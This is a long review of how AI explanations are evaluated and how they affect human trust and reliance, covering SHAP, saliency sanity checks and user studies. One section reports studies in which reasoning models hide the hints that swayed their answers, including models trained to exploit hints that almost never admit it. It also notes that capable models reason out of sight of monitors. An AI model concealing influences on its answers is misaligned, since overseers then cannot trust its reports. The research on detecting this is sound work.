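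The proof doesn't specify how to define v(S), and the choice can determine whether debt appears in the explanation at all. For example, a score might not use the debt field, giving 30% to applicants with missed payments and 10% to everyone else. Suppose half of all applicants have missed payments, and the same applicants have heavy debts. The average score is 20%. Learning only that an applicant has heavy debts raises the expected score to 30%, because every applicant with heavy debts has also missed payments. By the calculation above, debt and missed payments then get 5 points each. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations of this kind, but they also describe a common shortcut that treats the features as independent. Under the shortcut, knowing the debt alone leaves the expected score at 20%, so debt gets 0 points and missed payments get 10.

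Both calculations are correct, but the first would mislead an officer who wants to know whether the score used the applicant's debt. The shortcut has a drawback too, because it evaluates the model on combinations that no real applicant in this example has, such as heavy debt with a perfect payment record.

### Heatmaps from scrambled models

Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare others with, so they need indirect tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

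Two of the methods passed because their maps changed substantially. Plain gradient maps show how much a small change in each pixel would move the output, and GradCAM uses the gradient at one of the network's late layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, producing practically the same maps even when the network was entirely random. Such maps cannot help find a fault in a model, because a model without the fault would produce them too.

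Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and a related method, which both multiply a gradient by the pixel values. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. By then, the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, had almost no relation to those in the original map. Multiplying by the input makes the shape likely to remain visible. Where a pixel's value is zero, the product is zero for any model, so a handwritten digit on a black background shows through whatever the network has learned. Someone who saw the bird-shaped map could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

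Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of those labels, which was possible only by memorising them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps.

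*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, the heatmaps of a good network and a random network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object and trained networks to respond to only one of them. Both plain and guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

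This reply weakens the general case against Guided Backpropagation, but on the original tasks its maps still did not show whether a network was trained or random. A hospital would have to run such a test on its own scans and model. Passing would be only modest evidence that the maps are accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

### When methods disagree

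In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the methods put different features at the top, ordered them differently or disagreed about the direction of an effect. They cared little about differences in the raw scores, which they thought were not comparable between methods.

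Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that are also in the same position. If two lists of five features share four, but only one has the same rank in both, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.2. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and the methods often disagreed.

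They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do. One of the interviewees had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another, and said the prediction could be trusted only with the first. This is a worrying way to choose, because although a bankruptcy ought to count towards refusal, the explanation was supposed to show whether it did in this model.

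Two methods can disagree without either being mistaken. In the example of the score that never reads the debt field, debt gets 5 points or none depending on what the calculation assumes. An officer who sees only one list cannot know that another method would have produced a different one. Agreement is not very reassuring either, because LIME and the usual SHAP shortcut both treat features as independent and may agree on a wrong answer where features are strongly related.

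### Small changes in the input

An explanation of one applicant's score would be of little use if it changed completely when the applicant's income rose by one euro. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this kind of instability as

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for inputs x′ close to x

where e(x) is the list of attribution scores for the input x. A large L means that some tiny change in the input produces a big change in the explanation. They tested LIME, SHAP and five other methods on tables of data, handwritten digits and photographs.

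Researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network still classified it as a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the heatmap looked completely different. The researchers had searched for the worst alteration they could find, so this result shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is typical. However, random noise added to handwritten digits also changed the explanations considerably while barely affecting the prediction, and LIME was among the methods most affected.

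Some of the variation in explanations comes from the explanation method. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that LIME draws a new random set of variants of the input on every run, so it can explain the same output differently each time. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise. SHAP's estimates also vary with the sample, and they are less reliable when features are correlated.

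The model can also make explanations unstable. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's simplest experiment, LIME and SHAP were stable when they explained a linear classifier and unstable when they explained a small neural network. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that for several methods, including SHAP, a smoother model guarantees more stable explanations. A model that is not smooth can give two nearly identical inputs the same score for different reasons, and faithful explanations of those scores should then differ too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this when an engineer is looking for bugs, but they prefer explanations that omit the unstable parts when someone wants to understand the underlying phenomenon.

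Stability is worth checking, but it is a poor substitute for faithfulness. A program that printed "existing debt, missed payments, income" for every applicant would get a perfect L of zero. The simplest test of stability is to run the same method several times on the same input. Any variation comes from the method alone, so an officer should not draw conclusions from a ranking that changes between runs.

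### Why a faithful explanation may not expose a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that an explanation that passes all these tests may still fail to show whether the decision was wrong. They distinguish two ways a loan refusal can be wrong. It is normatively wrong if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically wrong if the applicant's true risk, given the recorded features, is below the bank's limit. They then consider what an applicant could prove by combining an explanation with common sense about lending, assuming for the sake of argument that the common sense is correct.

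Suppose the van buyer learns from a counterfactual explanation that the application would have been approved with 4,000 euros less debt. The buyer replies that two people who differ so little should get the same decision. If that's true, one of the model's decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval of the imaginary applicant with less debt, in which case both should have been refused.

Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have lowered the buyer's estimated risk. This seems backwards, and if it is, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near this applicant. But the error may be too small to change the decision. If the buyer's true risk is 28% rather than the estimated 31%, it is still above the 20% limit. The error may also be in the estimate for a similar applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "somewhere inaccuracy". Nearly every model has some, so it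 is a very weak reason for reversing a particular decision.

They reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision hardly ever changes among similar cases. An applicant might find that two missed payments practically guarantee refusal and object that a long record of steady employment should be enough for a loan. The argument is less clear-cut here. If steady employment is enough and the applicant has it, the refusal is wrong. But the applicant could have shown that from that rule and the refusal alone, so the anchor adds little.

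Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could do better. One is a mistake in the data. Suppose the bank has recorded missed payments by someone else with the applicant's name. If the model approves the applicant once someone corrects the record, a bank that trusts its model no longer has a basis for the refusal. A list of factors can help here, but the recorded value reveals the mistake, not the weight attached to it. Another kind of evidence is relevant information that the model never had, such as the applicant's month in hospital.

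The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. A bank could train 100 models by the same procedure on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Suppose 65 refuse the buyer and 35 approve. Either 35 or 65 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues think such evidence can warrant a reversal, and it is certainly a reason for a person to look at the file. But the smaller group can never exceed half the models, so this lower bound alone can't show that the refusal is more likely wrong than right.

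Their argument is about proof, and a user who only has to decide which outputs to check can rely on weaker evidence. Knowing how often stray highlights coincide with errors would be enough for the dermatologist, but LIME and SHAP do not provide that information.

### Reasoning traces and planted hints

A reasoning trace may leave out something that influenced the answer, even though the model writes the trace on the way to that answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing material, such as a suggested answer, to questions. The material swayed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention it.

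Researchers rarely know what caused an output, which was the difficulty Adebayo and colleagues faced with heatmaps. In this method, researchers plant one cause themselves so that they know it. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

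Chen and colleagues applied this test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking trace was not evidence of faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

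Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the model's answer to the suggested one in more than 10,000 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

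These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but that doesn't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The choice of standard greatly affects the results. Young also scored the same cases with a second procedure, which counted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

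| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

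The phrase search and the judge differ by 43 points on the professor hint. The phrase search counts a trace as acknowledging the hint if it mentions the professor's opinion, even if it then presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The judge was told to look for signs that the answer depended on the hint. No one labelled the cases by hand, so the study doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. It would be a mistake to quote either one as the faithfulness of reasoning traces.

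A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Hints changed the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6% of runs and those of Seed-1.6-Flash in 22.4%. Qwen's traces acknowledged the influence 68.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% for Seed's. Multiplying the share of changed answers by the share without acknowledgment shows that both models gave answers with a hidden influence in roughly 14% of runs.

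Many users see only the final answer, not the trace. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A short answer omits nearly everything in the trace, so these counts do not establish Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. Whatever its cause, the omission matters to readers because a rationale in the final answer may leave out an influence that the trace would have revealed.

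A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, especially if it was already unsure and has only four options. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to write more faithful traces, uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. If the model then gives the wrong answer that the hint suggested, chance is a much less likely explanation.

Even this version checks for only one cause. A trace that omits a hint that changed the answer is unfaithful in at least one respect, but one that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than a low score is of unfaithfulness.

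### Translating internal activity into text

More capable models may write less of their reasoning in the trace. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can reach an answer without writing down the steps, a reader can't assume that the trace contains them.

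One response is to read the model's activations directly. These are the numbers a language model computes internally as it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn activations into a text description and another to turn the description back into activations. Training rewarded the pair for closely reconstructing the original numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when it had not written this.

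The training did not directly reward faithfulness. A description has to contain enough information for the second copy to rebuild the numbers, but some of its sentences can still be false. Because the two copies train together, they could in principle start using some words in ways a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, and found in separate tests that the descriptions became more informative during training. Even an accurate description of the activations would not show which of them produced the answer. Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

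## Questionnaire evidence: when explanations raise or lower reported trust

The most direct way to find out whether explanations affect trust is to ask people. Participants use a system with or without explanations, then rate their agreement with statements about it. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested a nutrition app this way in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Participants rated statements such as "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" and "The information provided by the system is believable" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers often average such ratings into one trust score per person and compare the groups.

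### What a trust score measures

Longer questionnaires cover several aspects of trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) used Körber's 19-item questionnaire. It covers the system's reliability and predictability, as well as the person's general tendency to trust, their familiarity with automated systems and their attitude to the system's engineers. An explanation of a single output is unlikely to change the last three much, so an average over all 19 items can hide an effect. If an explanation raised the answers to ten items by half a point and didn't change the others, the average would rise by only about a quarter of a point.

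Researchers usually check that the items belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between two of them. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, an experiment from 2016, asked learners on an online course four questions about how the course graded their essays, and got an alpha of 0.83. By this formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.55. With 19 items, an average correlation of only 0.17 would be enough for an alpha of 0.8, so a long questionnaire can look consistent even if its items have little in common.

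A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. Kizilcec asked learners how well they understood the calculation of their grade, how fair and how accurate the process was, and how much they trusted their fellow students to grade them fairly. An explanation that only taught learners how the calculation worked would raise their trust score through the first question. The last question is about trust in the other students rather than in the algorithm.

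People may also answer two sets of trust questions about the same system differently. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, asked participants whether they agreed with "I trust the autonomous system", and later gave them a longer set of trust questions. Of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, 27 gave answers at least two points apart on a ten-point scale. Winikoff excluded these 27 people from the analysis, which is reasonable if they were careless. But some of them may have answered carefully and thought the questions were about different things.

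Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because a trust score is one number for the whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on which outputs a person follows. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Attitudes can also differ from behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

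Questionnaires are still the right tool for some purposes. A hospital that wants to know why its doctors avoid a diagnostic system should ask them, and only the doctors can say whether they feel they understand it.

### Explanations that raised trust in no condition

Papenmeier and colleagues tested whether people trust a system more when its explanations are faithful. Their participants, 286 of whom gave valid answers, acted as a social media administrator and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same 15 tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's label beside each. Depending on the group, the classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst classifier was essentially the best one, trained on reversed labels.

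Some groups saw no explanation, and the others saw four highlighted words in each tweet. The faithful version highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, while the unfaithful version highlighted words the researchers had picked at random. To check the difference, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original labels at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

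The average trust scores were:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations did not raise trust in any of the classifiers. Both kinds lowered trust in the best classifier, and random highlights lowered it in the middle one. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Participants were well placed to notice accuracy, since most people have a view on whether a tweet is offensive and the participants had just labelled the same tweets.

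The separate ratings of predictability suggest that people's general impression of a system affects their answers to specific questions. A classifier that always gives the opposite label is exactly as predictable as the original, but participants rated the worst classifier at about 2.0 for predictability and the best at about 3.0.

The table also shows that without explanations, participants rated the best classifier 0.4 points above the middle one, but with faithful highlights, the difference was only 0.1. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would mean that faithful explanations had made participants worse at telling a good classifier from a mediocre one in their ratings. With roughly 32 people in each group, though, it could easily be chance.

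Papenmeier and colleagues also measured behaviour by counting how often people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, people did this in 36% of possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. The group that saw no highlights therefore reported the most trust but was misled least often. The researchers suggest that people reflect when they fill in a questionnaire but may follow a label without thinking. Another possibility is that highlighting a rude word makes a wrong "offensive" label look right. The figures are uncertain because this classifier made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the behavioural results ambiguous.

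### When the output or the reasons are not what people expected

Papenmeier and colleagues think that trust in the best classifier fell because the highlights clashed with people's expectations. In their explanation, a reader assumes that an insult makes a tweet offensive, then sees that the classifier relied on words that merely tend to appear in offensive tweets. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure people's expectations.

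Kizilcec did. In the online course, 103 learners graded their own essays before receiving a grade from other students, which an algorithm had adjusted for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if their own grade was more than two points higher than the one they received. At random, learners saw the grade with a one-sentence statement that it came from their peers, the grade with a paragraph about the adjustment, or the grade with that paragraph and the original peer grades. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was:

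| Information shown | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and original peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The amount of information made no significant difference to trust among learners as a whole. But disappointed learners trusted the process much less than the others, except when they saw only the paragraph about the procedure. Kizilcec explains this with procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair.

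This is the best evidence here that expectations matter, because Kizilcec assigned the information at random and found that its effect depended on whether learners were disappointed (p = 0.035). The information changed the gap in trust between the two groups by 1.18 points, of which 0.70 came from higher trust among disappointed learners and 0.48 from lower trust among the others. Kizilcec concludes that transparency did not affect people whose expectations were met. The statistics are consistent with that conclusion, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

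It is also unclear whether the learners' reassurance was justified. The same algorithm graded everyone, so the differences in trust within each column do not reflect differences in its quality. Kizilcec had no instructors' grades to compare the learners' grades with. In an earlier online course, Kulkarni and colleagues had found that 66% of unadjusted peer grades were within 10% of the instructor's grade, while the rest were further off. Some of the disappointed learners may have had good reason to complain.

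### Too much detail

Kizilcec recommends "not too little and not too much" transparency, because trust among disappointed learners fell from 3.72 to 2.77 when they also saw the original grades. The extra information may have confused them, since learners who saw the grades reported understanding less than those who saw only the procedure. It may instead have drawn their attention back to the bad grade, in which case a shorter display of the same grades would have lowered trust just as much. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the longest version differed from the others in both length and content.

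Winikoff's experiment has a similar difficulty. It concerns software agents that act on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, so a program can list the reasons for any action. In one example, an agent gets its staff card to fetch coffee from an office kitchen. A full explanation gives six reasons, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that its colleague Ann was not in her office, where there is a coffee machine, and that it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent used its own card instead of a colleague's. That takes only two reasons, that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

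Winikoff showed 104 people scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3.0 and 3.2 for both with full explanations. The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both systems, but the difference between full explanations and none was not. Winikoff nevertheless says in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust.

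Firmer evidence of a related effect comes from asking participants whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were significantly less confident of this than people who saw none. Yet when participants later compared both kinds of explanation for these two scenarios, they tended to prefer the full ones. A company that asked customers which explanations they liked best could therefore choose ones that made customers less confident in the product.

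Contrastive explanations are shorter, but they are also more relevant if they answer the question people have in mind. In one of the two scenarios, the contrastive explanation said why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. Winikoff suspects that many people had not thought of throwing it and wanted the reason the explanation left out, that the pancake was ready to flip. So the experiment gives some reason to prefer focused explanations to exhaustive ones, but it doesn't show that length itself lowers trust.

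### Explanations that readers cannot use

Papenmeier and colleagues' random highlights are an extreme example of an explanation that nobody can use. With the 76% classifier, these highlights lowered people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.7 to 2.9 and their trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights lowered neither. With the best classifier, random highlights lowered trust no more than faithful ones did. These results support the idea that useless explanations reduce trust, at least when the system also makes noticeable mistakes.

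The loss of trust may have helped people correct the classifier's mistakes. Those who saw random highlights beside the 76% classifier's labels replaced a wrong label with the right one in 19% of the possible cases, compared with 5% for those who saw no explanation. They had become more sceptical of a system that was wrong about a quarter of the time, although the highlights contained no information about which labels were incorrect.

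These results do not show how an accurate explanation affects trust when it is too technical for its reader. Kizilcec's paragraph about the procedure mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have understood. It still coincided with higher trust among disappointed learners, but they may have responded to the plainer statement that the system corrected for biased graders.

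### Explanations that reveal a fault

People should trust a system less when an explanation shows that it is faulty, as the graduate students did when they saw that Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier was detecting snow. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) studied a system whose fault was discrimination. They deliberately biased a model against women, then asked 350 people to use its predictions to help judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Among the ten applicants in the first round, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

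Some participants saw a bar chart of how each feature, including gender, had affected the prediction. They rated the model as less fair than participants without the chart did, and agreed less that it worked well. The explanations had no significant effect on the other trust ratings. The lower ratings were an appropriate, if limited, response to the fault the chart revealed.

Participants who saw the chart nevertheless made decisions closer to the biased model's, predicting on-time repayment for fewer women than those who did not see it. Some wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, but Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions. Accuracy also rose, but only because the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the biased model tended to give the right answer. Judging by a questionnaire alone,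 the explanations would have seemed to make people more cautious about the model.

The chart was less helpful for spotting bias when the model used an applicant's university instead of gender. Attending a women's college then counted against an applicant, but participants who saw this did not rate the model as less fair. One explained a prediction of late repayment by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues then told participants about the model's bias and, in one group, which universities had mostly female students. Among participants who had the chart, this information lowered fairness ratings and led them to approve more women. They needed to know that university was standing in for gender before they could recognise the bias.

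### Explanations that say nothing

Trust can also rise for no good reason. In a 1978 experiment described by Eiband and colleagues, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. According to Papenmeier and colleagues' account of the experiment, the empty reason no longer had this effect when agreeing had greater consequences.

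Eiband and colleagues call such reasons placebic explanations and tried them in their nutrition app. Thirty people, ten in each group, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and did not like salad. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the app calculated calorie and nutritional needs from the mother's details, and also saw how certain it was of its recommendations. The number of people in each group who agreed or strongly agreed was:

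| Statement (out of 10 people) | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| I feel I have understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

More people felt they understood the app after placebic explanations than after real ones, although four people given real explanations agreed strongly and nobody given placebic ones did. Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests because the groups were so small. The difference on the first statement, 2 versus 9 out of 10, is still unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). But ten people per group are far too few to show that placebic explanations work as well as real ones.

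The placebic explanations also had a little content. One told users that the app's recommendation would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her diet too much, so anyone who believed this claim had a reason to choose salad when the app recommended it for lunch. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, compared with nobody in the group without them. The reason was a poor one, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, and the "real" explanations also described calculations that never took place.

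Eiband and colleagues point out that if researchers compare explanations only with no explanation, they can't tell whether people responded to the content or just to the presence of some text with "because" in it. Adding a group given placebic explanations would help to separate the two.

Two later studies tested explanations that had content but did not describe the system properly. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task where they could hardly judge whether it was right. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw "bogus" explanations, plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those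 who saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

Neither study replicates the nutrition experiment, and they measured different things, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The results may differ because people have their own opinions about songs, as they do about offensive tweets, and can compare the AI's answer with them. Bad explanations may raise trust mainly when people can't judge the output for themselves, which is when they most need good explanations. This would also fit Papenmeier and colleagues' results, but none of these experiments varied only how easy the output was to judge.

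### Trust in whoever made the system

People may trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its explanations. In Winikoff's study, for example, participants' general attitude to technology correlated with their trust in both the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study, even after learning that the model was biased, wrote that an AI is usually better than a professional, "let alone an amateur like me".

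Beliefs about who made the system could matter in the same way, which is presumably why Körber's questionnaire covers attitudes to engineers. They seem especially likely to matter for eco-feedback tools, which show people the environmental effects of what they do. *eRollin' On Green* (Cech and Wagner, 2019) presents a case study of such tools for electric mobility. Suppose an app tells a commuter that travelling by electric scooter saved 400 grams of carbon dioxide. The commuter can't check this, and an explanation of the formula would help only a little, because the result also depends on estimates of the emissions from making the scooter and generating its electricity.

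Believing that university researchers built the app, rather than the scooter rental company, may do more to make the figure credible to the commuter than any explanation could. This belief can be a good reason to trust the figure, since the company would profit from exaggerating the savings. But none of the experiments described here varied the system's supposed maker, so they do not show how strong the effect is or whether it outweighs that of an explanation. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same figure and explanation and changing only the maker's name. If trust rose when a university's name appeared on the company's app, the rise would be as unwarranted as one produced by a placebic explanation.

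## Decision experiments: when explanations help people catch AI errors

A bank would learn more by checking whether its loan officers catch a credit score's mistakes than by asking how much they trust the score. Decision experiments test whether people catch an AI's mistakes by giving them cases with known answers, showing the AI's advice beside each case, and comparing people who see explanations with people who don't.

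Many early experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people who saw them did better than people working alone. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight comparisons and found that the AI alone did better than people using it in all of them. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people classified 51.1% of the reviews correctly on their own and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone got 87.0%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more, including an explanation they haven't read, will raise their accuracy.

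### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 crowd workers either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. A bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews gave participants a reason not to copy the AI.

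Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, a percentage that tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Some groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Either LIME or one of the researchers picked the highlights.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw highlights got 88%. No explanation did significantly better than showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

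For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because they accepted its advice more often in both cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, which is why Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, recommend studying accuracy and reliance together.

Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also highlighting evidence for the opposite label whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be partly because the AI was unsure about 25 reviews in each set but still right about 18 of them, so people who agreed with it less across all 25 would reject more correct labels than wrong ones.

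The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights explaining its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned after each answer whether they had been right, noticed the mistakes and began to rely on the AI less. But people who saw only the confidence got the same feedback, so this doesn't really explain why the highlights helped.

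### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, which would account for most of these results. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights an opening sentence that praises the special effects, when the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may show exactly what led the AI to its label, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check whether the label is right.

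Both explanations are highlighted text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether it is useful. Fok and Weld think faithfulness also matters less than verifiability, at least for a single decision. For example, a valid proof shows that a theorem is true even if the mathematician first guessed it. Unfaithful explanations are therefore less of a worry, but only for people who can check the answer. A dermatologist can't confirm a diagnosis from a heatmap, so the heatmap's faithfulness still matters.

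Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better than both the person and the AI alone. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations.

There are reasons to be wary of this remarkably clean split. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already published, so knowing that an explanation had worked could have made it look more verifiable. They count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among their five successes, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed a quiz experiment by the same researchers among those in which the AI would have done better alone. The split would be more convincing if independent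 judges rated how verifiable each explanation was before they saw the results.

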